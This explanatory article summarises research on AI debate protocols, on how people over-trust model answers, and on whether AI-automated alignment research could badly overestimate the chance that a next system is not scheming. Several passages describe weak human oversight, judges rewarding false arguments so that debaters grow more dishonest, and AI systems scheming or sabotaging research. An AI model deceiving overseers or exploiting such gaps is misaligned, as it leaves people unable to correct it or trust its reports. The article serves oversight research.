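Irving replied that the safety of debate depends on two things. The full check, in which a human answers every question, must stay safe under small changes, and debate must produce the same result as some version of that check. A systematic bias can make the full check itself unsafe. He called this a big issue and said better protocols might protect against some kinds of bias. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, also has to assume good human input, whether real or simulated.

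So far there is little evidence that training produces the behaviour described in the theorem, even with a reliable judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models in place of the human. Bob's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Models up to eight times as large did no better.

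Guan and Hou attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and the way language models learn. But they updated Alice only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds. That is too little training to rule out simpler explanations, and they say the results don't refute the theory.

### What people do with a model's answer

How well people judge claims when they know an AI system's answer is a separate empirical question. In 2022, Bowman and others found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without its help. This seemed to show that people could use a model's help and still catch its errors.

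*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses those conversations and suggests a simpler explanation. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most often right when they sent none. We would expect this if people answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

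A team can score higher than either of its members this way even if the person catches none of the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 55 per cent. The model is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses their own answer when they know it and the model's when they don't, the team scores 82 per cent. On questions too hard for anybody to know the answer, the team does exactly as well as the model alone.

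The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because hard questions could produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the original experiment, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to finish reading. Recchia and colleagues point out that people could seldom have known those answers already, so the simple strategy wouldn't have helped and doesn't explain any improvement on those questions.

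Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions while talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, but people using it were right only 69 per cent of the time. A second group, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, scored 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

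The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of the 106 participants, all freelancers, answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received research questions from the model, meant to help them check its answer.

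People with these research questions were right 73 per cent of the time and people without them 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75 per cent, so about 16 hours of research per person brought no improvement. For the answers the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

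On average, participants became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it, which can be reasonable. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time, and 20 minutes of research finds a contradiction in 20 per cent of cases where it is wrong and 5 per cent of cases where it is right. Somebody who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75 to 78 per cent, but somebody who finds one should lower it to 43 per cent. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 71 per cent. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people were misreading what they found. Their research helped a little, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

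These results come from an old model, non-experts and only 12 wrong answers, and the experiments didn't test debates with several rounds. Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about whether better methods could work. In earlier experiments, people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a method of this kind had beaten a frontier model that simply argued for its own answer.

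Judges may reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides collections of flawed solutions in which experts have marked the errors, so researchers can check whether a judge found the real error. It also distinguishes two ways judges can fail on harder questions. They may make more mistakes without favouring either side, which gives debaters less to learn from. Or their mistakes may reward false arguments, in which case further training makes the debaters more dishonest.

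### Research that reviewers approve

Irving's example of a systematic bias was optimism, because people love to think new safety schemes might work. This matters for a widely discussed plan in which AI systems take over more and more of the research into making their successors safe. The plan would ultimately produce an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing its own goals.

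Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Human judgement is systematically flawed on some of the research tasks, such as deciding what a test on a small model implies about a more powerful one. If people train the AIs by approving or rejecting their work, the training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others.

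For example, suppose that among 1,000 research papers, 100 contain an error of a kind that reviewers catch nine times in ten, and another ten contain an error that reviewers never catch. The reviewers find 90 errors and miss 20. Training then reduces errors of the first kind to ten and has no effect on the second kind. The reviewers now find only nine errors, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but they still miss 11. The share of errors they miss has risen from 18 per cent to 55 per cent.

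This example assumes that the hidden errors stay equally common, but they could become more common if they make results look better. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An AI system doing research might, for instance, include the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The volume of work could also pressure reviewers to check it quickly.

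People can combine papers wrongly even if each paper is sound. Suppose the next system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten papers each triple the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in 59,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is still about 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be more common in research done by AIs, because copies of a model have the same training.

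In most sciences, experiments eventually expose mistakes like these. In AI safety, an overly optimistic estimate could lead people to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error, and the release may be impossible to undo.

Bowkis and colleagues think debate could help by splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones, as long as those are easier. But experts would still disagree on some of them, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols don't properly handle evidence with shared sources of error. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator can describe how a few subclaims depend on one another, but the protocol assumes a rule for deciding whether the main claim is true, given the answers to the subclaims. People may be least able to judge whether that rule is right when the main claim is that a new AI system is safe.
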